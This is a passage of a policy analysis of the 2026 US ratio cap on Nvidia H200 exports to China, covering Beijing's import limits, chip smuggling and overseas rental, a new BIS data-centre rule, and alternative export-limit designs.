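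Prices in China also suggest that Chinese import controls, rather than the American cap, limited supply. A server with eight H200s was on offer there for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) at the end of October, roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Eight of the chips cost about $216,000 at the reported export price. Although a gap that large usually indicates a tight export limit, hundreds of thousands of H200s were sitting in Hong Kong with American permission but without permission to enter the mainland. Whoever had import permission, or got around the requirement, collected the quota rent.

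### Do 600,000 chips fit the revenue?

Reuters attributed the figure of 600,000 H200s to two people familiar with the matter. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes, so these chips should count towards the cap even though they had not reached the mainland.

They do not fit Nvidia's reported sales. *$5.4 Billion In Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) Chips Sit Idle In Hong Kong* (Prior, 2026) gives a price of $27,000 a chip, at which $2.4 billion buys about 89,000. Sales in the previous quarter add little. Even if Nvidia's data centre revenue was as high as $100 billion that quarter, 1 percent of it would pay for only 37,000 more. The total is 126,000 at most, leaving out any sales in the last weeks before the halt. Selling 600,000 chips would have brought in about $16 billion.

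Prior's article is a weak source for the price. It values demand for 2 million chips at $5.4 billion, but its own price per chip gives $54 billion. The lower total would require a price far below what any H200 sells for.

Nvidia or its partners probably still owned most of the chips in Hong Kong. The Financial Times reported in August that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s that it had built largely for Chinese customers. Adding the chips already sold, up to 126,000, brings the total close to the Reuters figure, although some of those sold had already gone to the mainland.

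The American tariff makes this explanation less plausible, because Nvidia owes it when the chips enter the United States for testing. On 600,000 chips at $27,000 each, the tariff would be about $4 billion, a large sum to pay before finding buyers who could take delivery. Reuters' sources may have overstated the number of chips, or customers may have paid deposits that Nvidia had not yet booked as revenue.

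### Beijing's limits on imports

In most earlier cases the importing countries complained that they could not buy enough, but under the chip cap the importing government turned down most of what its companies had ordered.

Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and other companies in July that they could apply to buy limited numbers of H200s to train AI models, The Information reported. The total might be fewer than 200,000 chips. For inference, or running finished models, officials wanted the companies to put Chinese processors first. Chinese chips lag most in training, so the policy let in American chips for that work and kept inference, the largest and steadiest market, for domestic makers.

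Each purchase also needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, according to Tom's Hardware. Regulators told buyers to use most of their American-licensed chips in Hong Kong rather than on the mainland. The city doesn't have enough electricity for them. Each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, needs about 1.5 kilowatts, so 600,000 chips would need 0.9 gigawatts, roughly a tenth of the city's peak demand.

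The idle computing power in Hong Kong was about one and a half times what CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce in all of 2026. Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington research group, told Prior that Beijing's choice suggested it "does not view short-term advantages as decisive". Chinese officials may also have doubted that American permission would last, and the November halt would have confirmed those doubts.

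Beijing's limits continued a policy from 2025, when regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in its weaker H20 chip, discouraged companies from buying it, and announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's antitrust law. The limits were hardly retaliation for the cap, since the January rule allowed sales that BIS had previously refused. China retaliated more directly against American chip rules in December 2024. A day after Washington tightened its controls, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in electronics and weapons. It suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce.

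Chinese demand for Nvidia's products continued despite the limits on the H200. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards. These cards are weak enough to comply with American controls, and the 50 percent cap did not apply to them. Their combined list price was more than $35 billion, nearly 15 times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in its best quarter.

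### How much smuggling?

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Two days earlier he had conceded under oath to House lawmakers that some Nvidia chips had reached China, which contradicted his earlier statements, Meeks said. Huang maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and told senators he had "great confidence" that its own customers did not send chips to China (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*).

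The largest recent estimate, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, is that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity have ended up in China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, 2026). If a chip and its share of the surrounding equipment draw 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that is 750,000 to a million chips, about as many as the cap allowed. Many were probably Blackwell chips, which are more powerful than the H200 and which no American licence covers.

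Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence from trade statistics. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China, because China registers where goods were made and Taiwan registers where it ships them. China's State Council compared customs records in a similar way to measure rare earth smuggling. The gap alone shows only that servers passed through other countries, and most kinds of server are legal to sell to China. But the servers arriving from Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which suggests that they contain AI chips. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026, more than three times Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the two quarters to October.

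SemiAnalysis sells its data to investors and has kept much of it private, so outsiders cannot check the 1.5 gigawatt figure. The $11 billion figure is easier to check, but it may include some lawful servers and would exclude chips that importers declared as something else.

The cap caused little of this smuggling. Smugglers mostly supply chips that the United States refuses to license at all. In October, mainland sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million) for a Blackwell server. Some H200s also reached the mainland through intermediaries. If they came from the licensed stock in Hong Kong, the people moving them were evading Beijing's limits more than Washington's.

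Smuggling could still loosen the cap. Nanos and colleagues believe that the United States is the largest source of chips re-exported to China. If some of those chips were H200s that sellers had counted as American sales, every two of them raised the legal export limit by one chip. There is no public figure for how many there were.

### Renting chips abroad, and Nvidia's 51 percent

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling access to computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A cloud company in a third country could therefore lawfully rent a Chinese customer access to a chip that the customer could not have imported.

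Nobody has measured Chinese developers' use of rented chips abroad as closely as smuggling. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports of Chinese developers using advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, but gave no figures (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). SemiAnalysis leaves rented chips out of its $11 billion figure.

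Downing (2026) reported on 9 November, in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, that Nvidia had told its overseas cloud partners to keep at least 51 percent of their capacity for non-Chinese customers. This suggests that some partners were renting about half their chips or more to Chinese customers, since Nvidia would otherwise have had no need to set this minimum.

Nvidia's demand is also a ratio rule, though set by a company rather than a government. A partner may rent 49 chips to Chinese customers for every 51 it keeps for others, a cap ratio of 0.96, nearly twice that of the American export cap. The incentives are the same, because a partner with eager Chinese customers can rent more chips to them if it finds more customers elsewhere. It therefore has reason to offer those other customers discounts, or to count a Chinese company's foreign affiliate as non-Chinese.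 Nvidia can punish partners by refusing them new chips, but it depends on their reports of who the customers are.

On 30 November, Nvidia said it would extend its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, to AI cloud companies outside the United States, covering more than 100,000 chips.

### The BIS rule of 19 November

The rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is a TPP of 12 million. That is about 760 H200 chips, or 95 servers of eight, at a TPP of about 15,800 each. It is about 330 of Nvidia's B200 Blackwell chips, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each.

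The BIS threshold applies to the computing power that Chinese companies use, and operators must add together data centres that they run as one system. It is a fixed amount, equal to about 760 H200s, whereas Nvidia limits Chinese customers to 49 percent of a cloud company's capacity. Nvidia's limit is stricter for companies with fewer than about 1,550 H200s, and the BIS threshold is stricter for larger ones. A partner with 100,000 H200s could rent 49,000 to Chinese customers under Nvidia's terms, but without a licence the BIS rule would allow only about 760.

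Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of such past arrangements contestable. According to Nanos and colleagues, the rule also leaves a gap, because Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. If H200s in those data centres count as American use, they also raise the cap on exports to China.

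The new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand exempts deliveries to companies with American headquarters if the exporter reports them. An American cloud company can thus keep building in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor needs a licence for the same chips.

The rule also formally ended most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its ratios for cloud companies and its unused controls on AI model weights. That left the 50 percent cap as the main ratio in American chip controls, and by then Nvidia had stopped exporting under it. BIS kept the rules that extend American controls to many chips made abroad.

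Companies reacted within days. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Korean press report that Nanos and colleagues cite. The server makers Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders, banks paused loans for data centres, and operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips. On 23 November, the day Huang returned, the US government blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had bought Nvidia chips, and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Congress is investigating Megaspeed over possible diversion, but Huang has testified that he does not believe it sent chips to China.

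## Arguments for and against rationing AI chips by ratio

Nvidia stopped shipping chips to China before exports came near the cap, so the events of 2026 settle few of the arguments about it. The cap has three aims: serving American buyers first, limiting China's computing power, and keeping some foreign sales and income. The Bureau of Industry and Security states the first two in the rule's preamble, which says that exports should not use up foundry capacity that American buyers need and that China's computing capabilities should not exceed "the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". The third comes from President Trump, who asked for a quarter of the revenue when he announced the H200 sale. A ban would limit China's computing power but give up the sales and income, while unlimited sales would keep the income without limiting China's computing power.

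### Were American buyers short of chips?

American buyers were short of AI chips before the rule began and remained so through 2026. In November 2025 Huang said that "cloud GPUs are sold out", meaning the AI chips that cloud companies rent out (Nvidia, 2025). The following August, the company told investors that its customers' forecasts implied a doubling of revenue in the next year, but that shortages would hold growth to about 70 percent. Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, put the unmet demand at more than $100 billion. Analysts expected revenue of about $411 billion for the current year, so the missing 30 percentage points of growth come to roughly $120 billion, some of it foreign demand.

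Waiting times varied widely. A manager at a large reseller told Martin that some companies might wait eight to twelve months for their equipment. Another seller said that Dell and MSI quoted 12 to 16 weeks, while Supermicro, which had built up stock, could ship certain models in about two weeks.

Nvidia named memory as its main limit. CNAS had reported in January that SK Hynix, which makes about 60 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory, had sold all its 2026 output, and that Micron could meet only half to two thirds of its main customers' demand. In October Nvidia announced deals with six suppliers of chip packaging, testing and other parts, but the extra supply will arrive only in 2027 and 2028, according to Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*.

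Sellers have an interest in advertising strong demand, and Nvidia helps finance some of the demand for its chips. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2'26–FY'27 earnings* lists up to $105 billion of credit support tied to a single OpenAI campus in Ohio. But Nvidia had also committed $279 billion to secure supply and capacity, which it is unlikely to have done if it doubted the shortage.

### What exports to China cost American buyers

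The ratio gives Nvidia little reason to fill American customers' orders sooner. Nvidia had earned nearly all of its H200 allowance before the rule existed, and selling a newer Blackwell chip in Texas does not entitle it to export an H200. Only the exporter's separate promise not to delay American orders protects those customers.

IFP warned that H200s made for China would compete with Blackwell chips for memory, processors and packaging. An H200 carries 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, compared with 288 for the B300, Nvidia's improved Blackwell chip, so two H200s use about as much memory as one B300.

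| H200s Nvidia must make to export 850,000 | B300s it could have made with the memory | Value of those B300s |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000, if it first sells the 700,000 reportedly in stock | About 73,000 | $3.7 billion |
| 850,000, if it has no stock | About 416,000 | $21 billion |

Nvidia reported data centre sales of $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October. Buyers of newer chips would therefore have lost about 3 percent of one quarter's supply in the first case and about a fifth in the second. The true figure depends on how many H200s Nvidia made after January, which it has not disclosed. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes estimates of the memory, packaging and wafers in each chip, which outsiders could use to check exporters' promises.

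Stopping the exports would not have ended the shortage either. CNAS estimates that the cap allows exports of 850,000 H200s. At the reported price of $27,000 each, those chips are worth about $23 billion, less than a fifth of the unmet demand, and most American buyers wanted newer chips.

### How much computing power is too much?

A ratio limits China's computing power relative to America's. This makes sense if the two countries are in a race and the size of the American lead is what matters. But if China needs only a certain amount of computing power to build a dangerous system, a limit that rises with American purchases will eventually let China reach that amount, however much America has.

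The H200 sale looks modest on the relative measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI computing power at more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026. The H200 is an H100 with more memory, so each one counts as one H100 equivalent. CNAS's early-2025 estimates of each country's share would give the United States about 11.2 million of these and China 2.1 million, or 19 percent of the American total. Another 850,000 H200s would raise China to about 27 percent.

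CNAS notes that the American lead will grow if American computing power keeps tripling each year while exports stay fixed. After one such year, the United States would have about 33 million H200 equivalents and China about 3.4 million, or 10 percent of the American total. The Chinese figure includes the full H200 allowance and the 390,000 H200 equivalents that CNAS expected Chinese factories to make. It leaves out newly smuggled and rented chips, which might add a million or more.

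The sale looks large in absolute terms. CNAS calculated that the cap would let China buy twice the computing power of the world's largest data centre, and nearly as much as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. CNAS judged this enough to train models as good as the best American ones of the time. But one company would need to gather most of the chips to train such models, and American officials approved no more than 100,000 for each buyer.

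### Did the cap keep foreign sales?

The cap allowed sales that a ban would have prevented, but they brought in little. Nvidia's best quarter for licensed sales to China produced $2.4 billion, about 2 percent of its data centre revenue. Chips that Nvidia had designed for China made up about 15 percent of its sales while the United States still allowed their export, according to Epoch AI. At that share, they would have brought in about $16 billion in the same quarter.

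Nvidia assumed no data centre revenue from China in its August forecast to investors, according to Stan (2026) in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*. It also excluded China from its November forecast of $130 billion for the next quarter, according to Wraight (2026) in *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*.

The Treasury did not gain much either. Lewis (2026), in *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, cites an estimate that the 25 percent tariff would raise $6.5 billion, or 0.13 percent of American tax revenue. The tariff on $2.4 billion is only $0.6 billion. Beijing's import limits explain most of the shortfall, so a higher ratio would not have helped.

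### How chips differ from palm oil, gas and vaccines

The United States has less control over AI chips than Indonesia has over its palm oil, which weakens a cap's effect on supply. Indonesia grows its own palm oil and can stop ships in its own ports, whereas most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, and the United States controls them through rules on foreign products made with American technology. Even if the cap made home sales more profitable, Washington could not order a Taiwanese foundry to make more chips, and it depends on Taiwan's cooperation to trace them. American and Chinese buyers wait in the same queue, so an export can delay an American order even if the chip never enters the United States.

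The cap is easier to run because there are few sellers. Indonesia had to check several hundred coal miners, but Nvidia designs nearly all the chips the American cap covers, so officials can compare its records with those of its foundry and a few server makers. However, a dominant company can discount its home sales without outsiders noticing, and it can lobby for a looser rule. Its decisions can also end the legal trade, as happened with H200s when Nvidia decided to stop shipping in November.

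Chips also lose value quickly. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, by January 2026 the H100 brought in less than 10 percent of Nvidia's AI revenue and the B300 most of it. Ageing helps the security aim, because an unused allowance is worth less each year. On the assumptions above, 850,000 H200s would fall from about 8 percent of American computing power to 2.5 percent in a year. But ageing undermines the shortage argument, because Americans no longer compete for the chips that the rule lets China buy.

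Buyers use up gas and palm oil, but a chip works for years, so even a small yearly allowance adds up to a large stock. A chip's owner can also rent it remotely to someone in another country. An export cap doesn't prevent this, so the November rule on data centres had to cover it separately. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents that rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing limits through third countries. Chips have one advantage for enforcement over goods such as rice, because software can report where they are. CNAS recommended that BIS require such location checks.

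### Huang's case for selling

Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told senators on 3 December that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI systems on American technology. That is why he wants to sell to China. He also said that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. Any cap ratio below 1 is consistent with this second principle.

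Huang argues that a ban would leave the Chinese market to Huawei and push Huawei to develop chips that compete with Nvidia's. Nvidia would profit from wider access, as ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) points out, but the argument could still be right. Chinese companies have placed orders for Nvidia's unrestricted RTX Pro 5500 cards, worth $70 billion by one report, which suggests that they still prefer its products after four years of controls. Nvidia can fill only about 1 percent of those orders over the next few months because it cannot make enough cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order*.

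The same orders weaken Huang's claim that restrictions drive customers away. Beijing's import limits weaken it further, because they reserved most of the market for Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei even after Washington allowed H200 sales. American sales might still slow Huawei's progress in training chips, where Beijing was willing to let in some H200s.

### The case for selling nothing

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, opposes selling powerful chips to China at any ratio. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that chips are the main bottleneck to powerful AI, that China is several years behind in making them, and that the most important systems will probably be built during those years. He compared defending such sales as a way to spread American technology to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that an American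 company had made the casings. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers and would benefit if they had fewer chips.

Amodei and Huang disagree mainly about timing. Which chips Chinese companies prefer in 2035 matters little if the next few years are decisive, but if the competition lasts for decades, losing the Chinese market could be costly and a few hundred thousand ageing chips would matter less. Even in the short term, the H200 is a significant addition to China's chip supply. Lewis notes that Huawei did not plan to release a comparable chip until the end of 2027, almost two years after the American rule.

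A complete ban on sales would also have limits. China already gets restricted chips through smugglers and foreign data centres, and a ban would give smugglers more customers. But a ban would be simpler to enforce, because officials would not have to tell licensed H200s from smuggled ones. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, testifying in June, emphasised controls on the machines that make chips, which limit Chinese production as well as imports.

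CNAS also prefers strong controls, but its objection to the January rule is more practical. It argues that BIS cannot verify what happens to chips inside China, where the law requires companies to assist the military and security services. It also predicts that chipmakers will use the H200 decision to ask for permission to sell better chips. Trump had considered allowing a Blackwell chip before he settled on the H200, according to Lewis. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the change by saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology", BIS reported. That principle could justify raising the limits whenever a new generation comes out. As of early December, BIS had not done so, and exports had stayed far below the level CNAS feared.

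### Beijing and the allies

Chinese officials want to avoid depending on chips that an American president can cut off, while Chinese AI developers mostly want more computing power now. Beijing has long accused Washington of using national security as an excuse to hold back Chinese industry. Its worry about dependence is reasonable, because Washington stopped exports of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again within four months. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20s it could not sell, according to Nvidia (2026). Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

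In January 2026 Beijing restricted the H200 without formally banning it. Customs agents were reportedly told not to let the chips in, while officials told companies to buy them only when "necessary". CNAS leaves open whether the vagueness was deliberate, but argues that it gave Beijing leverage over Washington and helped Huawei grow. The restrictions also left Chinese developers with less computing power than the American rule allowed, which is a serious loss if Amodei is right about the next few years.

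America's allies have a different complaint. The promise about delays covers only American customers, so a German or Japanese order can wait behind a Chinese one. CNAS points out that this conflicts with Washington's programme to sell AI technology to its allies. Governments have objected to American ratios before. Morrison Foerster notes that American partners protested against the AI Diffusion Rule of 2025, and two members of the European Commission argued at the time that the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits.

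Adding allied purchases to the base of the cap would let China buy more chips without getting allies theirs any sooner. On CNAS's estimates, counting all 2 million H200s sold worldwide would raise China's limit from 850,000 to 1 million. Extending the promise about delays to cover allied orders would protect them without giving China more chips.

### Other ways to limit exports

Instead of a ratio, officials could set a fixed cap on the total processing performance (TPP) of all chips exported to China. American sales would not change the cap, so sellers would have no reason to inflate them, and an H200 bought in the United States and smuggled to China would not raise the legal limit. The Diffusion Rule's quota for an ordinary country, 790 million TPP, would allow about 50,000 H200s. A fixed cap suits the goal of keeping China below a certain level of computing power, but there is no agreement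 on what that level should be, and companies would lobby to raise the cap every year.

A ratio over the last twelve months would count only recent American purchases. Nvidia does not publish these by model, so suppose Americans bought 100,000 H200s in the year before the rule. At $30,000 each, they would have cost $3 billion, or about 1.5 percent of Nvidia's data centre revenue at its late 2025 rate. The limit, at half of that number of chips, would be 50,000, compared with 850,000 under the present rule. If Americans had bought 300,000, the limit would be 150,000. It would approach zero as Americans stopped buying the chip. But the same rule would allow many exports of the newest chips, which Americans buy most, so officials would still need a ceiling on performance.

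**A ratio across all products.** Every AI chip sold to Americans would count towards a single limit in TPP. If the United States has 11.2 million H200 equivalents, including chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres, half of that is 5.6 million, more than six times the present limit. If Nvidia's chips made up 60 percent of American computing power, its limit would be about 3.3 million, still well above the 2 million H200s that Chinese companies had ordered by January. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* warns that its figures are estimates because companies do not consistently publish their sales, but no plausible error would make this cap tighter than the present one. Each Blackwell chip sold in Texas would increase the amount Nvidia could export, giving it a reason to serve American buyers. But China's allowance would triple every year that American computing power tripled.

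**First refusal for domestic buyers.** The GAIN AI Act would have let Americans buy the chips before they went to China. This is the most direct way to serve domestic buyers, and it adjusts to a shortage without anyone having to forecast it. The act would also have blocked exports while Americans were still waiting for comparable chips, which might have stopped exports altogether in 2026. Once American orders were filled, though, first refusal would not limit how much China could buy.

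**Auctioned licences or a tariff.** An auction would let the government collect the quota rent that a cap creates, as officials once considered doing with soybean licences. If Chinese buyers would pay $20,000 more than Americans for an H200, 850,000 licences could raise up to $17 billion, while a 25 percent tariff on the same number of chips at $27,000 each would raise $5.7 billion. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for licence applications, so Congress would have to change the law and a court might still object. Beijing's import limits would reduce the proceeds, because bidders would pay little for licences to export chips that China would not let in. A tariff without a cap would not limit the number of chips exported, since buyers who valued them enough would pay it.

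The table compares the limits on H200s, using the assumptions above.

| Design | H200s or equivalents China could buy | What would raise the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Present rule | 850,000 | More H200 sales to Americans |
| Fixed number at the Diffusion Rule's country quota | 50,000 | A decision by officials |
| Ratio over the last twelve months | 50,000 to 150,000 | More recent H200 sales to Americans |
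| Ratio across all products | 3.3 to 5.6 million | More sales of any AI chip to Americans |
| First refusal | Whatever Americans decline | Weaker American demand |
| Tariff alone | No limit | Does not apply |

Three of these designs use the same 50 percent figure, yet their limits range from 50,000 to 5.6 million chips. The choice of which sales to count matters far more than the percentage, which has been the focus of public debate.

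Officials could also combine these tools. A fixed total in TPP would limit China's purchases, the promise about delays would protect American buyers, and the tariff would bring in some income. Because each part would serve one aim, officials could change one without disturbing the others. A fixed total would still need a rule for rented chips, since a Chinese company that reached its limit could otherwise rent the same chips abroad.
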